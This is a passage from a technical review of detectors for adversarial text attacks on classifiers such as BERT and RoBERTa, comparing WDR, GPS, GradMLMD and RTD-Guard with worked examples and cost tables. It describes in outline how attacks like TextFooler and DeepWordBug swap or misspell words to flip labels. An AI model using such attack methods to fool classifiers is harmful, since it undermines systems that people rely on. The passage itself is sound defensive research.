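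None of the four attacks in TextShield's main tests uses gradients. TextFooler deletes words, PWWS compares output probabilities, and the two genetic attacks pick positions at random. Deletion is loosely connected to gradients, because setting a word's embedding to zero lowers the confidence by roughly wᵢ · ∂F/∂wᵢ. But that approximation holds only for small changes, and removing a word is rarely one. The derivation does not explain why saliency should reveal randomly chosen positions. Even so, TextShield's detector reached an F1 of 92.9% against the original genetic attack on AG News, slightly above its 92.2% against PWWS. Gradients evidently carry a useful signal, but most of it probably comes from the fragility of the edited text rather than from the attacker's choice of words.

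### How well the scores find edited words

Tuck and Verma tested the practical question directly. They computed scores on edited texts and checked how high the edited words ranked.

Their main measure is *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), which search engineers use to judge lists of results. In its standard form, an edited word at rank r scores 1/log₂(r + 1) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.23 for twentieth. Dividing the total by the total for a perfect ranking gives a number between 0 and 1. If an attack changed two words and they rank first and third, NDCG is 1.5/1.63, or 0.92. If they rank tenth and twentieth, it is 0.32.

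Plain gradients ranked the edited words best across all three attacks. On AG News with RoBERTa as the victim, their NDCG for the top 20 exceeded 0.7 against TextFooler. Attention rollout was clearly worse against the two word-level attacks but stayed competitive against DeepWordBug's misspellings. GPS adds up the scores of a word's tokens, which may partly explain this, since a misspelling that splits into several tokens gets a higher total under any of the scoring methods. All the methods did worse on IMDB, where the edited words are ranked against more words.

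Recall here is the share of edited words that reach the top 20. On Yelp reviews with RoBERTa, plain gradients had a recall above 80% when an attack had changed between one and six words. Rollout's recall dropped sharply beyond six edits and fell below 40% for the most heavily edited reviews. Tuck and Verma attribute this decline to the number of edits.

Their random control suggests a different cause. Twenty words chosen at random from a text of N words should include, on average, 20/N of the edited words, however many there are. Recall for random words still declined in a similar way, so the heavily edited reviews were almost certainly longer. Recall also has a ceiling. If an attack changes 40 words, the top 20 can include at most half of them. The advantage of gradients over rollout is still convincing because both were tested on the same texts. The effect of edit density is much less certain,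 and a test on reviews of equal length would settle it.

### Does better ranking mean better detection?

Tuck and Verma then correlated ranking quality with detection accuracy. Each group below except the last contains 24 results, one for each combination of score (four, including random selection) and other test conditions. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated.

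| Results compared | Spearman correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.655 | < 0.001 |
| TextFooler | 0.517 | 0.010 |
| DeepWordBug | −0.103 | 0.633 |
| AG News | 0.903 | < 0.001 |
| Yelp | 0.723 | < 0.001 |
| IMDB | 0.255 | 0.230 |
| All 72 results | 0.365 | 0.002 |

The paper's abstract gives a correlation of 0.65 for word-level attacks, but that figure is for BERT-Attack, and TextFooler's is clearly lower. The 24 results in each group also aren't independent, because they come from testing the same four scores repeatedly. A high correlation mostly confirms that plain gradients tend to do best on both measures, while random selection and rollout do poorly on both.

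In Tuck and Verma's results, good ranking did seem to help against DeepWordBug on AG News and Yelp, where switching from random words to gradient-ranked words raised accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points. On IMDB, even random words gave about 93% accuracy, leaving little room for improvement. IMDB therefore combines the lowest ranking quality with the highest accuracy, and pooling it with the other datasets can hide a positive relationship between ranking quality and accuracy within each one. This could explain the DeepWordBug figure more simply than Tuck and Verma's conclusion that character-level attacks disrupt the model in a different way, which makes ranking less relevant.

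The same results probably weaken the IMDB correlation. Against the two word-level attacks on IMDB, gradient ranking improved accuracy by 7 to 15 points over random selection. Calculating the correlation separately for each attack on each dataset would test this explanation, but each calculation would have only eight results.

### More integration steps

An appendix to the extended GPS paper tests integrated gradients in a single setting: TextFooler attacks on AG News, with RoBERTa as the victim.

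| Steps | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | NDCG | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.798 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.803 | 0.640 | 0.043 |
| 25 | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.817 | 0.813 | 0.644 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.811 | 0.774 | 0.882 | 0.824 | 0.645 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 0.823 | 0.772 | 0.920 | 0.839 | 0.645 | 0.296 |

Going from 10 to 100 steps raises F1 by 3.6 points, almost entirely through higher recall, and takes about seven times as long. On a balanced test set, these figures imply that the false-positive rate also rises, from about 23% to 27%. NDCG hardly changes after 25 steps, so the extra steps improve detection but barely help locate the edited words.

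Tuck and Verma suggest using 50 to 100 steps for integrated gradients when operators have the time, but in one test condition they got better results with plain gradients, which take less computation. With the same dataset, victim and attack, plain gradients reached an accuracy of 0.887, compared with 0.823 for integrated gradients at 100 steps, and their NDCG was also higher. One possible reason is that a plain gradient measures how unstable the prediction is at the edited text itself. Integrated gradients average over a path that starts from an empty input, and most of that path may lie far from the fragile region that the attack has found.

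### Choosing a score

With full access to the victim model, the plain gradient is the best default. It is simple, takes little compute, and outperformed rollout and Grad-SAM at finding edited words. DeepSHAP is a reasonable alternative for recurrent victim models, on which Huber and colleagues obtained good results with it. None of the studies discussed here compares the two methods on the same victim model and attacks, so choosing between them is partly a matter of convenience.

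Combining several scores may help. Shen and colleagues removed one score at a time from TextShield and measured the drop in final accuracy on AG News, with a small convolutional network as the victim. Averaged over four attacks, removing the plain gradient lowered accuracy by 7.6 points, and removing any one of the other three scores lowered it by 4.6 to 4.8 points. They rank LRP second and guided backpropagation last, but by these averages guided backpropagation is second and LRP is last, and the differences are too small to mean much. TextShield's corrector also affects final accuracy, so these results don't isolate how much each score adds to detection.

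A defender who can read attention weights but cannot compute gradients could use rollout, but it is hard to recommend. In 17 of the 18 GPS test conditions, its detection accuracy was within about three percentage points of that of random word selection.

A defender who can only query the victim model must estimate Shapley values by sampling, hide words and measure the effect, or compute gradients on a *surrogate*, a separate model that imitates the victim. Tuck and Verma propose surrogates but don't report testing them. Hiding words is safer because it measures the victim itself.

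## Scoring words by hiding them

A gradient estimates how the prediction would respond to a very small change in a word. Hiding the word and running the victim model again measures how the prediction changes when the word is missing, which is closer to the information a detector needs. This requires extra runs of the model, usually one for each hidden word.

### Word-level Differential Reaction

WDR measures how far the predicted label stays ahead of its rivals when one word is missing. Let y* be the label that the victim model predicts for the full text x. Mosca and colleagues replace word xᵢ with an unknown-word token, run the model again and compute

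WDR(xᵢ) = f(x∖xᵢ)[y*] − max f(x∖xᵢ)[y]

where f(x∖xᵢ)[y] is the logit for label y without word xᵢ, and the maximum runs over every label except y*. A positive score means that the prediction survives without the word. A negative score means that another label has overtaken it.

The victim model predicts positive for the edited film review, in which "tough" replaced "worst" and "silly" replaced "sick". Hiding "tough" gives logits of 2.14 for negative and −1.50 for positive, so the score is −1.50 − 2.14 = −3.64. The model predicts negative for the original review. Hiding "worst" gives logits of 1.68 for negative and −1.75 for positive, so the score is 1.68 − (−1.75) = 3.43, and the prediction stays negative.

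| Hidden word (original / edited) | Score in the original | Score in the edited review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| worst / tough | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| sick / silly | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| realized | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Only the two swapped words have negative scores. However, hiding "realized", which carries no sentiment, lowers the margin by 1.59 in the edited review but does not change it in the original.

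The formula subtracts only the highest logit among the other labels, so each word gets one score regardless of how many labels the model has. The defender can compute the score from unrounded probabilities instead of logits, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. In a two-label model, a score of −3.64 means the probability of the predicted label has fallen to about 2.6%.

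Mosca and colleagues used Shapley values to show that the first three scores in the sorted list had the most influence on their trained detector. They attribute this to most attacks needing only two or three swaps. Attacks are harder to detect in short texts. A detector trained on IMDB reviews had an F1 of 92.1% on other IMDB reviews but 74.1% on much shorter film reviews. An unaltered one-line review may contain a single word of praise, and hiding it can change the label just as hiding a word an attacker swapped in does.

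### Sensitivity in GPS

WDR looks only at the victim model's output. GPS looks at the embedding of the whole text, one step earlier. Tuck and Verma compute its sensitivity scores as follows:

1. Run the text through the victim model and average the final-layer vectors of all its tokens, leaving out special tokens such as the one that marks the start of the text. This average, called a *mean-pooled* embedding, is the reference e.
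2. Rank the words by importance, usually with plain gradients, and select the top K. The default is K = 20.
3. Replace the first selected word with a [MASK] token, leave the rest of the text alone, and compute the new average ẽ₁. Put the word back and repeat for each of the others.
4. Score each selected word k by the cosine distance between the two embeddings:

sₖ = 1 − (e · ẽₖ) / (‖e‖ ‖ẽₖ‖)

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, with e = (3, 4), and hiding a word moved the embedding to (4, 3). The dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. If hiding another word moved the embedding to (6, 8), the vector would double in length, but the distance would be zero because cosine distance measures only the change in direction.

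The sensitivity score also has no sign, so a value of 0.04 could come from a word that supported the prediction or one that opposed it. WDR does show whether hiding a word changed the label.

Averaging over tokens also gives each token less weight in a long review than in a short news item, so the same kind of edit should usually produce a lower score in the review. A misspelling that the model splits into four tokens adds all four to the average, and GPS replaces them with one [MASK]. Some of the sensitivity of misspelt words may therefore come from how the model splits them.

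### How much more sensitive adversarial text is

For each of four ways of selecting words, Tuck and Verma averaged the sensitivity of the selected words over their 18 experiments. The last column below is the average of the detection accuracies they report for the same experiments.

| How GPS selects 20 words | Benign text | Adversarial text | Ratio | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.93 | 88.5% |
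| Attention rollout | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.91 | 79.1% |
| Grad-SAM | 0.014 | 0.027 | 1.84 | 84.6% |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.026 | 1.88 | 77.5% |

Although the cosine distance doubles from 0.014 to 0.028, the angle between the two vectors grows only about 1.4 times, from 9.6 to 13.6 degrees, because cosine distance grows with the square of the angle when angles are small. Adversarial text was the more sensitive kind in 88.9% of the experiments.

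Tuck and Verma explain the difference by where adversarial texts lie. A classifier divides possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and the borders between them are its *decision boundaries*. Earlier research on adversarial examples placed them close to these boundaries, where the boundary curves sharply and a small change to the input can change the label. Adversarial texts should lie there too, since most attacks stop as soon as the label changes. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) gives the same reason for its finding that TextFooler's edits are relatively easy to detect. The edits leave the text so near the boundary that hiding a word often undoes the attack.

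This explains WDR better than it explains GPS. Near a boundary, a small movement of the embedding is enough to change the label, but that doesn't explain why the embedding would move further. One plausible further assumption is that training a classifier pulls the embeddings of different labels into separate clusters. A text between two clusters could then move towards either when a word disappears, while a typical benign text stays within its own. Tuck and Verma's averages are consistent with this but don't test it. A natural test would compare adversarial texts with benign texts that also lie near a boundary.

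### What the random words imply

Hiding random words produces nearly the same ratio as hiding the words with the largest gradients, which suggests that the words the attacker changed are not the only unusually sensitive ones. TextFooler changes roughly 13 of the 215 words in an average IMDB review, so a random 20 would include about one of them. If only the changed words were unusually sensitive, that one word would need to be about 21 times as sensitive as an ordinary word to double the average. Gradient selection includes many more of the changed words, so its ratio would then be far higher than the ratio for random selection.

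Most of the extra sensitivity must therefore be spread across the text. Tuck and Verma similarly call the instability an intrinsic property of adversarial examples. But they also claim that edited words are disproportionately sensitive compared with naturally important ones, and these averages can't show that because they mix edited and unedited words. Their illustration does show such a contrast. In "The film was severely terrible", hiding the attacker's word "terrible" gives 0.028, while hiding "film" and "severely" gives 0.010 and 0.012. Hiding "awful", the word it replaced, gives 0.014 in the original sentence. However, one five-word sentence is weak evidence, and the example may be schematic, since its two key figures are identical to the overall averages.

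The control is less informative for short texts, because twenty random words are nearly half of an average AG News item and will include many of the attacker's words. Tuck and Verma report the ratio only as an average over all three datasets. A separate figure for IMDB would be much more convincing.

Gradient selection still produces a better detector, by 11 percentage points on average. Average sensitivity can't explain the gain, because Grad-SAM has the lowest ratio of the four and its detector still beats the random one by seven points. The gain may come from where the selected words are. If the trace includes the edited words, the detector can learn how their scores differ from the rest.

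The other explanation is that the random version lacks real importance scores. It sets the score of every selected word to 1, so it loses the information in the scores as well as the choice of words. Gradient scores also reflect the victim model's confidence, which alone could help to separate the classes. Rollout gives real scores that don't depend on the prediction, and its detector is barely better than the random one, which fits both explanations.

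Selecting words by gradient but setting all their importance scores to 1 would separate the two explanations. If accuracy stayed near 88%, the improvement would come mainly from which words are selected; if it fell towards 78%, it would come mainly from the gradient scores. Tuck and Verma don't report this test, so the 11 points are only an upper limit on the contribution of better word selection.

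### How many words to hide

Tuck and Verma varied K, the number of words hidden, from 5 to 50 for BERT-Attack edits with RoBERTa as the victim. Hiding 5 words kept over 98% of the F1 obtained with 50, and beyond 5 words F1 varied by less than 0.015. They recommend hiding 5 to 10 words as the best balance between detection and running time, which grows in proportion to K.

The 98% figure slightly overstates how well the small setting performs, because a useless detector that flags every text already has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set. If hiding 50 words gave an F1 of 0.85, 98% of that would be 0.83, which keeps about 91% of the advantage over flagging everything. The small setting is still a good choice, since it hides only a tenth as many words.

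Five words may be enough either because the top five contain the attacker's edits and the rest are irrelevant, or because the whole text is fragile. If the whole text is fragile, almost any five words would reveal most of the fragility, and more words would add little. Running the random control at K = 5 would help to distinguish these explanations. The result may also depend on the attack. BERT-Attack changes few words, and nobody has shown that five are enough for an attack that makes dozens of edits.

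### Hiding and refilling: GradMLMD

A [MASK] token hides a word but leaves a gap that ordinary text doesn't have. A *masked language model*, such as BERT or RoBERTa, is trained to fill such gaps. The 2023 paper on masked language models used one in a detector called MLMD. MLMD hides each word in turn, uses RoBERTa to predict the three most likely words for each gap, and runs the victim model on every refilled text. It flags the original text if the share of refilled texts whose predicted label differs from the original is above a threshold.

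The argument for refilling is that adversarial edits push a text away from the *manifold* of normal text, the region of the input space where ordinary writing lies. Because the language model was trained on ordinary writing, its suggestions should move the text back toward that region. A benign text is already there, so refilling should rarely change its label.

MLMD takes a lot of computation, since a text of n words needs n runs of the language model and 3n runs of the victim model. In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for words that MLMD could skip. They classed a word as unimportant if no more than one of its three refills changed the label. For TextFooler attacks on AG News with BERT as the victim, 70% of the words were unimportant. Skipping such words lowered F1 by at most 0.9 points across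 48 combinations of dataset, attack and victim model.

The same analysis also used a stricter definition, which counts a word as unimportant only if no refill changes the label. By that definition, 46% of the words were unimportant. Zhang and colleagues calculated the share for benign and adversarial texts and reported the lower one, which is almost certainly the adversarial share, because refilling rarely changes the label of a benign item. So in an average adversarial news item, more than half of the words could change the prediction with at least one of three plausible replacements. This is separate evidence that fragility is widespread, and it agrees with the random control in GPS.

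The important words aren't known in advance when a detector is in use, so *GradMLMD* computes the length of the loss gradient for each word, much as GPS does, and hides only the 30% of words with the longest gradients. The words it skips were unimportant in 86% of cases, but skipping words at random would have been right at least 70% of the time, because at least 70% of all words were unimportant.

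GradMLMD detects adversarial text almost as well as MLMD. In most of the 48 settings, its F1 was within half a point of MLMD's or above it. Zhang and colleagues count five settings with a noticeable drop. In the one they describe, PWWS attacks on AG News with a recurrent victim model, the drop was 1.1 points. With BERT as the victim, GradMLMD's F1 against TextFooler was 98.1% on AG News and 95.1% on IMDB. It was only about 87% on SST-2, whose texts average 20 words, so GradMLMD, like WDR, has trouble with short texts.

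Refilling seems worthwhile in this design. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that leaves the [MASK] tokens in place, and its F1 was lower in all 16 settings, by 3.6 points on average. That version also had one altered text per hidden word instead of three, which gives a coarser score. This probably explains little of the difference, since GradMLMD performed only slightly worse with a single refill.

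### Finding replaced words: RTD-Guard

GPS and GradMLMD both need the victim model's gradients. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses words without them, using a separate model to find words that don't belong.

That model is the discriminator from ELECTRA, a language model from 2020. During its training, a second model, the generator, replaced about 15% of the tokens in ordinary text with plausible alternatives, and the discriminator learned to tell which tokens were replacements. This is close to the task of finding an attacker's synonyms. RTD-Guard uses the discriminator as it comes, with no further training and no adversarial examples:

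1. The discriminator gives every token a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard hides the five most suspicious tokens, all at once.
3. The victim model classifies the original text and the masked text.
4. The score is the squared change in confidence for the label that the model first predicted. A score above 0.09, or a change of more than 0.3, leads to a flag.

In one AG News item about email fraud, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT's prediction changed from science and technology to world news, with a confidence of 0.54. The discriminator picked out "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", along with the unaltered word "chief" elsewhere in the item. With those hidden, BERT predicted science and technology with a confidence of 0.96. Its confidence in world news therefore fell from 0.54 to at most 0.04, a drop of at least 0.50, so the score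 was at least 0.50² = 0.25.

The discriminator doesn't have to find every edit. In a sports item with eleven swapped words, hiding five of them was enough to restore the correct label with 0.98 confidence.

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on 12 combinations of dataset and attack from the public benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, and it had the best or joint-best results in 11. For BAE attacks on IMDB reviews, at a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught 98.0% of adversarial texts, compared with 95.9% for WDR. The exception was the strict variant of TextFooler on IMDB, where it caught 96.3% and the benchmark's own detector caught 98.7%. RTD-Guard often leads WDR by only a point or two, so its main advantage is that it needs no adversarial training data and far fewer runs of the victim model.

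Zhu and colleagues also compared RTD-Guard with GradMask, a 2022 detector that hides the words with the largest gradients all at once. Hiding more words made GradMask worse, but RTD-Guard stayed stable or improved. Their explanation is that the largest gradients in a benign review belong to the words that express its opinion. When several of those words are hidden, the victim model's confidence drops and the review looks adversarial. RTD-Guard's discriminator instead selects words that fit their context badly, which in benign text tend to be names and rare terms. GPS is less prone to this problem because it hides one word at a time.

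The method of hiding words made little difference to RTD-Guard. On AG News, Zhu and colleagues tried deleting the suspicious tokens, replacing them with an unknown-word token, and refilling them with a language model. None of these beat plain masking by more than about half a point on any measure. GradMLMD does need refilling, but it measures something different. It counts changed labels after hiding single words, whereas RTD-Guard measures confidence after removing five suspicious tokens together, which is a much stronger intervention. Since deletion works about as well as masking, a defender can use it with a commercial classifier that may not recognise a [MASK] token.

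Zhu and colleagues conclude that detection depends mainly on accurately locating the altered words. The GPS results suggest caution, because hiding five random tokens might also shift the model's confidence on a fragile text. RTD-Guard's tests do not include this control. They also cover only word-level attacks on a BERT victim model, and the discriminator works only in the language it was trained on.

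### Counting the runs

The table gives the number of forward passes for a text of n words and for an average IMDB review of 215 words. GPS and GradMLMD each also need one backward pass to compute the gradients.

| Method | Runs of the victim model | Runs of another model | Total for 215 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | n + 1 | None | 216 |
| GPS, K = 20 | 21 | None | 21 |
| GPS, K = 5 | 6 | None | 6 |
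| MLMD | 3n + 1 | n | 861 |
| GradMLMD | 0.9n + 1 | 0.3n | 261 |
| RTD-Guard | 2 | 1 | 3 |

GradMLMD cuts MLMD's work by 70% but still needs more runs than WDR. With one refill per word instead of three, its total falls to 131 runs. RTD-Guard is faster because it needs few runs. It processed 2,444 AG News items in 35.3 seconds, compared with 384.1 seconds for WDR. The gap should be wider for film reviews, which are longer, because WDR's work grows with every word while RTD-Guard still runs the victim model only twice.

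## Preparing the scores: order, normalisation, masking and padding

Scoring a text produces a list of numbers. The length of the list depends on the text, and the size of the numbers depends on the scoring method and the victim model. A classifier needs a consistent input format, so the scores must be prepared first. Poor choices at this stage can erase the difference between edited and benign text, or add a difference that has nothing to do with editing.

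### From tokens to words

GPS adds up the gradient lengths of a word's tokens. Tuck and Verma chose the sum so that words with a complex structure count in proportion to their parts. In an invented example, the victim model splits "amateurish" into three tokens with gradient lengths of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and keeps "film" whole with a length of 0.4. The sum ranks "amateurish" above "film", 0.6 to 0.4, while the mean (0.2) and the maximum (0.3) would both rank it below. GPS measures sensitivity by hiding words, and it hides only the top K, so the choice of sum, mean or maximum can affect whether a word's sensitivity is measured.

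Summing is better justified for integrated gradients and Shapley values than for plain gradient lengths. Integrated gradients and Shapley values add up to the change in the model's output, and summing over tokens preserves that total, but taking means or maxima does not. Plain gradient lengths have no such total, so the best rule for them has to be found by experiment. Tuck and Verma report results only for the sum.

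TextShield doesn't seem to combine the scores of tokens that belong to the same word. Shen and colleagues cut or pad each text to 128 tokens and build a matrix with one row per token, so a word that BERT splits into three takes up three rows. The trace therefore grows when an attack misspells a word or swaps in a rare one, even though the number of words stays the same.

The paper is inconsistent about how many numbers each row has. The detector's formula uses only the scores for the predicted label, which gives one number per token, but the appendix describes one number per token for every possible label. In the appendix's format, a detector trained on film reviews, which have two labels, can't process traces from AG News, which has four. The detector that Huber and colleagues built from Shapley values has the same limitation. GPS and WDR don't, because their input size doesn't depend on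 the number of labels.

### Text order or sorted order

GPS, TextShield and the Shapley-value detector all keep the scores in text order. WDR sorts them by size. In the film review where "tough" replaced "worst" and "silly" replaced "sick", four of the WDR scores in text order are 0.79 for "absolutely", −3.64 for "tough", 2.43 for "realized" and −2.75 for "silly". Sorting these four from lowest to highest gives

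−3.64, −2.75, 0.79, 2.43

and the same positions in the original review give

3.43, 6.76, 6.86, 6.89.

Sorting the scores lets a simple classifier check whether the lowest one is negative, wherever in the review the attacker swapped a word. With the scores in text order, it would have to learn the same rule separately for every position. Sorting discards the positions and neighbours of the influential words, though only experiments can show whether a detector would benefit from that information. With two scores per word, as in GPS, the defender would have to keep each word's scores together when sorting, because sorting the two lists separately would pair one word's importance with another word's sensitivity.

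Sorted lists still differ in length, so Mosca and colleagues pad them with zeros. In WDR, a zero means that two labels are exactly tied, so this padding isn't neutral. Zeros at the end of an ascending list do little harm, since the detector relies mostly on the first few scores. But if the software pads before it sorts, the zeros in a short benign review move ahead of all the positive scores, and the review appears to contain several words that bring the prediction to a tie.

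### Cutting long texts and padding short ones

Huber and colleagues limit inputs to 100 words. This removes more than half of an average IMDB review, while an average AG News item fills fewer than half of the positions. They report that the whole process needed much more computation with longer inputs, which improved accuracy only slightly.

Their cut applies to the victim model as well, so the victim and the detector work from the same text, which matters more than the exact limit. TextShield's limit of 128 tokens removes at least 40% of an average IMDB review before scoring. If the deployed victim processes the full review, the scores describe a shorter text, which the victim might label differently, and the detector misses any edits in the removed part.

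The padding in Huber and colleagues' traces may not be zero either. They pad the text before running the victim model, so DeepSHAP also scores the padded positions. A padded position can get a nonzero score if one of DeepSHAP's reference texts has a real word there.

A GPS trace has one row for every word in the text. It needs padding only so that texts of different lengths fit into the same batch, and Tuck and Verma train on batches of 32.

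### A five-word trace

Tuck and Verma's example sentence, "The film was severely terrible", is short enough that we can build its whole trace by hand. With K = 3, GPS selects "film", "severely" and "terrible". The sensitivities below are published, but the importance values are invented because the illustration shows importance scores only as bars.

| Word | Sensitivity | Importance (invented) |
|---|---|---|
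| The | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0.010 | 0.30 |
| was | 0 | 0 |
| severely | 0.012 | 0.50 |
| terrible | 0.028 | 0.90 |

The zeros for "The" and "was" are placeholders. GPS never hid those words, so their true sensitivities are unknown.

GPS then normalises both columns and adds two more. The *mask channel*, which is unrelated to the [MASK] token, is 1 where GPS measured a word and 0 elsewhere. The *position channel* rises in equal steps from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end.

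A common way to normalise is to subtract the training mean μ from each score s and divide by the training standard deviation σ:

z = (s − μ) / σ

Assume that the measured sensitivities in the training data have a mean of 0.014 and a standard deviation of 0.007. "Film" then becomes (0.010 − 0.014)/0.007 = −0.57, "severely" becomes −0.29 and "terrible" becomes 2.0. For importance, assume a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20. If the software leaves the placeholders at zero, the detector's input is

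| Word | Sensitivity | Importance | Mask | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| film | −0.57 | −1.0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| was | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| severely | −0.29 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| terrible | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |

"Severely" now has an importance of 0 because its raw score was exactly average, while "The" has 0 because GPS didn't select it. The detector can distinguish the two cases using the mask channel.

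### What happens to the zeros

Applying the formula to every row turns a placeholder sensitivity of 0 into (0 − 0.014)/0.007 = −2. "The" and "was" would then score as far below average as "terrible" scores above it, although GPS never tested them. The software therefore has to reset these rows to 0 after normalising.

A network with a mask channel could learn to correct the mistake. A single linear layer can compute z + 2 − 2m, where the mask value m is 1 for measured words and 0 for unmeasured ones. This leaves measured scores unchanged and turns −2 into 0, but the network would still have to learn it from a few thousand examples. Without the mask channel, a detector cannot reliably distinguish an unmeasured word from a measured one with very low sensitivity.

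The placeholders also affect the mean and standard deviation. In an average IMDB review of 215 words, GPS measures 20 words and fills the other 195 rows with zeros. Including those rows would pull the training mean close to zero and make it depend mainly on the length of the training texts. Tuck and Verma avoid this by normalising "based on the non-zero values observed during training".

The GPS paper doesn't give its normalisation formula. The formula could use the mean and standard deviation, or it could divide by the largest training value, which would leave the zeros at zero, so they would not need to be reset. The paper links to the code, and anyone reproducing GPS can take the formula from there.

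The order of the steps is also unclear. The appendix text normalises the scores first and then adds the mask and position channels, but the caption of its architecture diagram puts normalisation last. The order in the text makes more sense, because normalising last would also apply the formula to the mask channel. The non-zero values of that channel are all 1, so their standard deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero. GPS's random control has the same problem in its importance channel, where every selected word has a score of 1.

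Tuck and Verma define the mask by non-zero entries, which is slightly risky because a measured score can also be zero. For example, hiding a word beyond the victim's maximum input length doesn't change the victim's output, so that word scores zero. Building the mask from the list of words that GPS selected is safer.

### Rescaling each text separately

Another common habit is to rescale every text so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. For the three measured words in the example, this gives

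0, 0.11, 1.

A benign sentence with half the sensitivity throughout would have scores of 0.005, 0.006 and 0.014. Rescaling these gives 0, 0.11 and 1 again, so the detector receives identical scores for both sentences. Tuck and Verma found that the sensitivity of adversarial and benign text differs by a factor of about two on average, so rescaling would remove the difference that is the main finding behind GPS. Dividing the scores by their sum, or standardising them with each text's own mean and standard deviation, removes it too.

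Rescaling the importance scores within each text, while leaving the sensitivity scores unchanged, could still be a useful experiment. Plain gradients of the loss are larger when the victim model is less confident, so the detector may be picking up low confidence rather than edited words. Rescaling would remove most of that information from the importance scores. If accuracy stayed the same, the detector wasn't depending on that information.

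The same property makes gradients awkward to normalise. In a two-label model, the gradients of otherwise similar texts at 60% and 99% confidence can differ fortyfold. Subtracting a mean would leave most of the confident texts bunched just below average and a few uncertain ones far above it. Taking logarithms of the measured scores first would spread them more evenly. Tuck and Verma don't mention a logarithm, so this is something to test rather than part of GPS.

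### How much normalisation matters

Huber and colleagues trained their detectors on raw and on normalised Shapley values. The raw results match their AG News scores, so they probably ran the comparison on that dataset.

| Classifier | Raw scores | Normalised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Random forest | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Support vector machine | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.67 | 0.65 |

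A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that is as far as possible from both, and in the linear version this boundary is flat. The largest change is a drop of two points.

This is reasonable evidence that normalisation is optional for Shapley values, but I wouldn't extend it to GPS. Shapley values for a classifier's probabilities already share a scale, because they add up to a change in probability. GPS combines cosine distances of around 0.02 with gradient lengths that could be hundreds of times larger or smaller. The type of detector also matters. A random forest only compares each score with a threshold, so multiplying all the scores by a constant can't affect it, but a recurrent network multiplies its inputs by learned weights, so a channel with very small values may have almost no influence early in training. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for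 GPS.

### Keeping the padding out of the result

The BiLSTM in GPS produces a list of numbers at each position in the trace. GPS combines these lists in three ways: a weighted average whose weights the network learns (*attention*), the largest value at each place in the lists (*max pooling*) and a plain average (*average pooling*). Unmeasured words and padding can distort all three.

The plain average is the easiest to work out by hand. Suppose every measured word has a sensitivity of 0.014 in benign text and 0.028 in adversarial text, and GPS measures 20 words. With the same assumed mean and standard deviation as before, these become 0 and 2. Averaging the normalised sensitivities directly, which simplifies what the BiLSTM does, gives the following results for texts of average length:

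| What the average includes | AG News, benign | AG News, adversarial | IMDB, benign | IMDB, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words, unmeasured at −2 | −1.07 | −0.14 | −1.81 | −1.63 |
| All words, unmeasured at 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Measured words only | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

Leaving unmeasured words at −2 gives a benign news item a higher score than an adversarial film review. Resetting them to zero corrects this, but the signal in the long review is still only a fifth as strong as in the short news item. Averaging over only the measured words removes the effect of length. Tuck and Verma say that their average ignores padding, but they don't say whether it also ignores unmeasured words.

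Their attention step ignores "padding or zero-valued positions". Attention gives each position a raw score r and a weight of exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all positions, so setting r to minus infinity gives a position zero weight. The effect is large in long texts. Suppose one measured word in an average IMDB review has r = 1 and all the other words have r = 0. That word gets 1.3% of the weight without masking and 12.5% if attention covers only the 20 measured words.

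They don't mention a mask for max pooling. If the BiLSTM's outputs in one dimension are −0.4, −0.1 and −0.3 for the real words and 0.05 for the padding, the maximum comes from the padding. Setting the padded positions to minus infinity before pooling again prevents this.

Padding can also affect the result earlier in the model. GPS passes each row through a linear layer before the BiLSTM, and linear layers normally add a constant, so rows of zeros become nonzero. The backward half of the BiLSTM then processes the padding at the end of the text before it reaches the last real word. Standard software can skip the padding if it is given the true length of each text. Otherwise, the detector's output for a text could depend on the lengths of the other texts in its batch.

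### When length gives the answer away

The amount of padding reveals a text's length. A detector can use length as a cue if the texts in the adversarial and benign halves of the data differ in length, which may happen when an attack succeeds more often at some lengths than at others.

Like padding, the mask and position channels carry information about text length. The mask channel shows the share of words that GPS measured, which is 20 out of 43 in an average news item and 20 out of 215 in an average film review. The steps in the position channel get smaller as the text gets longer. Deleting the padding therefore leaves some length information in place, so it is better to match the lengths of the two halves.

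A control can measure the length leak by replacing every score and mask value for a real word with 1, keeping the padding and positions, and retraining the detector. The retrained detector can learn only from length, so its accuracy on a balanced set should be about 50% if length doesn't help predict the label. If it reaches 65%, some of the real detector's accuracy may come from length. The control would be especially useful for DeepWordBug attacks on IMDB, where GPS reached about 93% accuracy even with randomly chosen words. Misspelled text may just be very easy to detect, but Tuck and Verma's results don't rule out a contribution from length.

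### Changing the victim model

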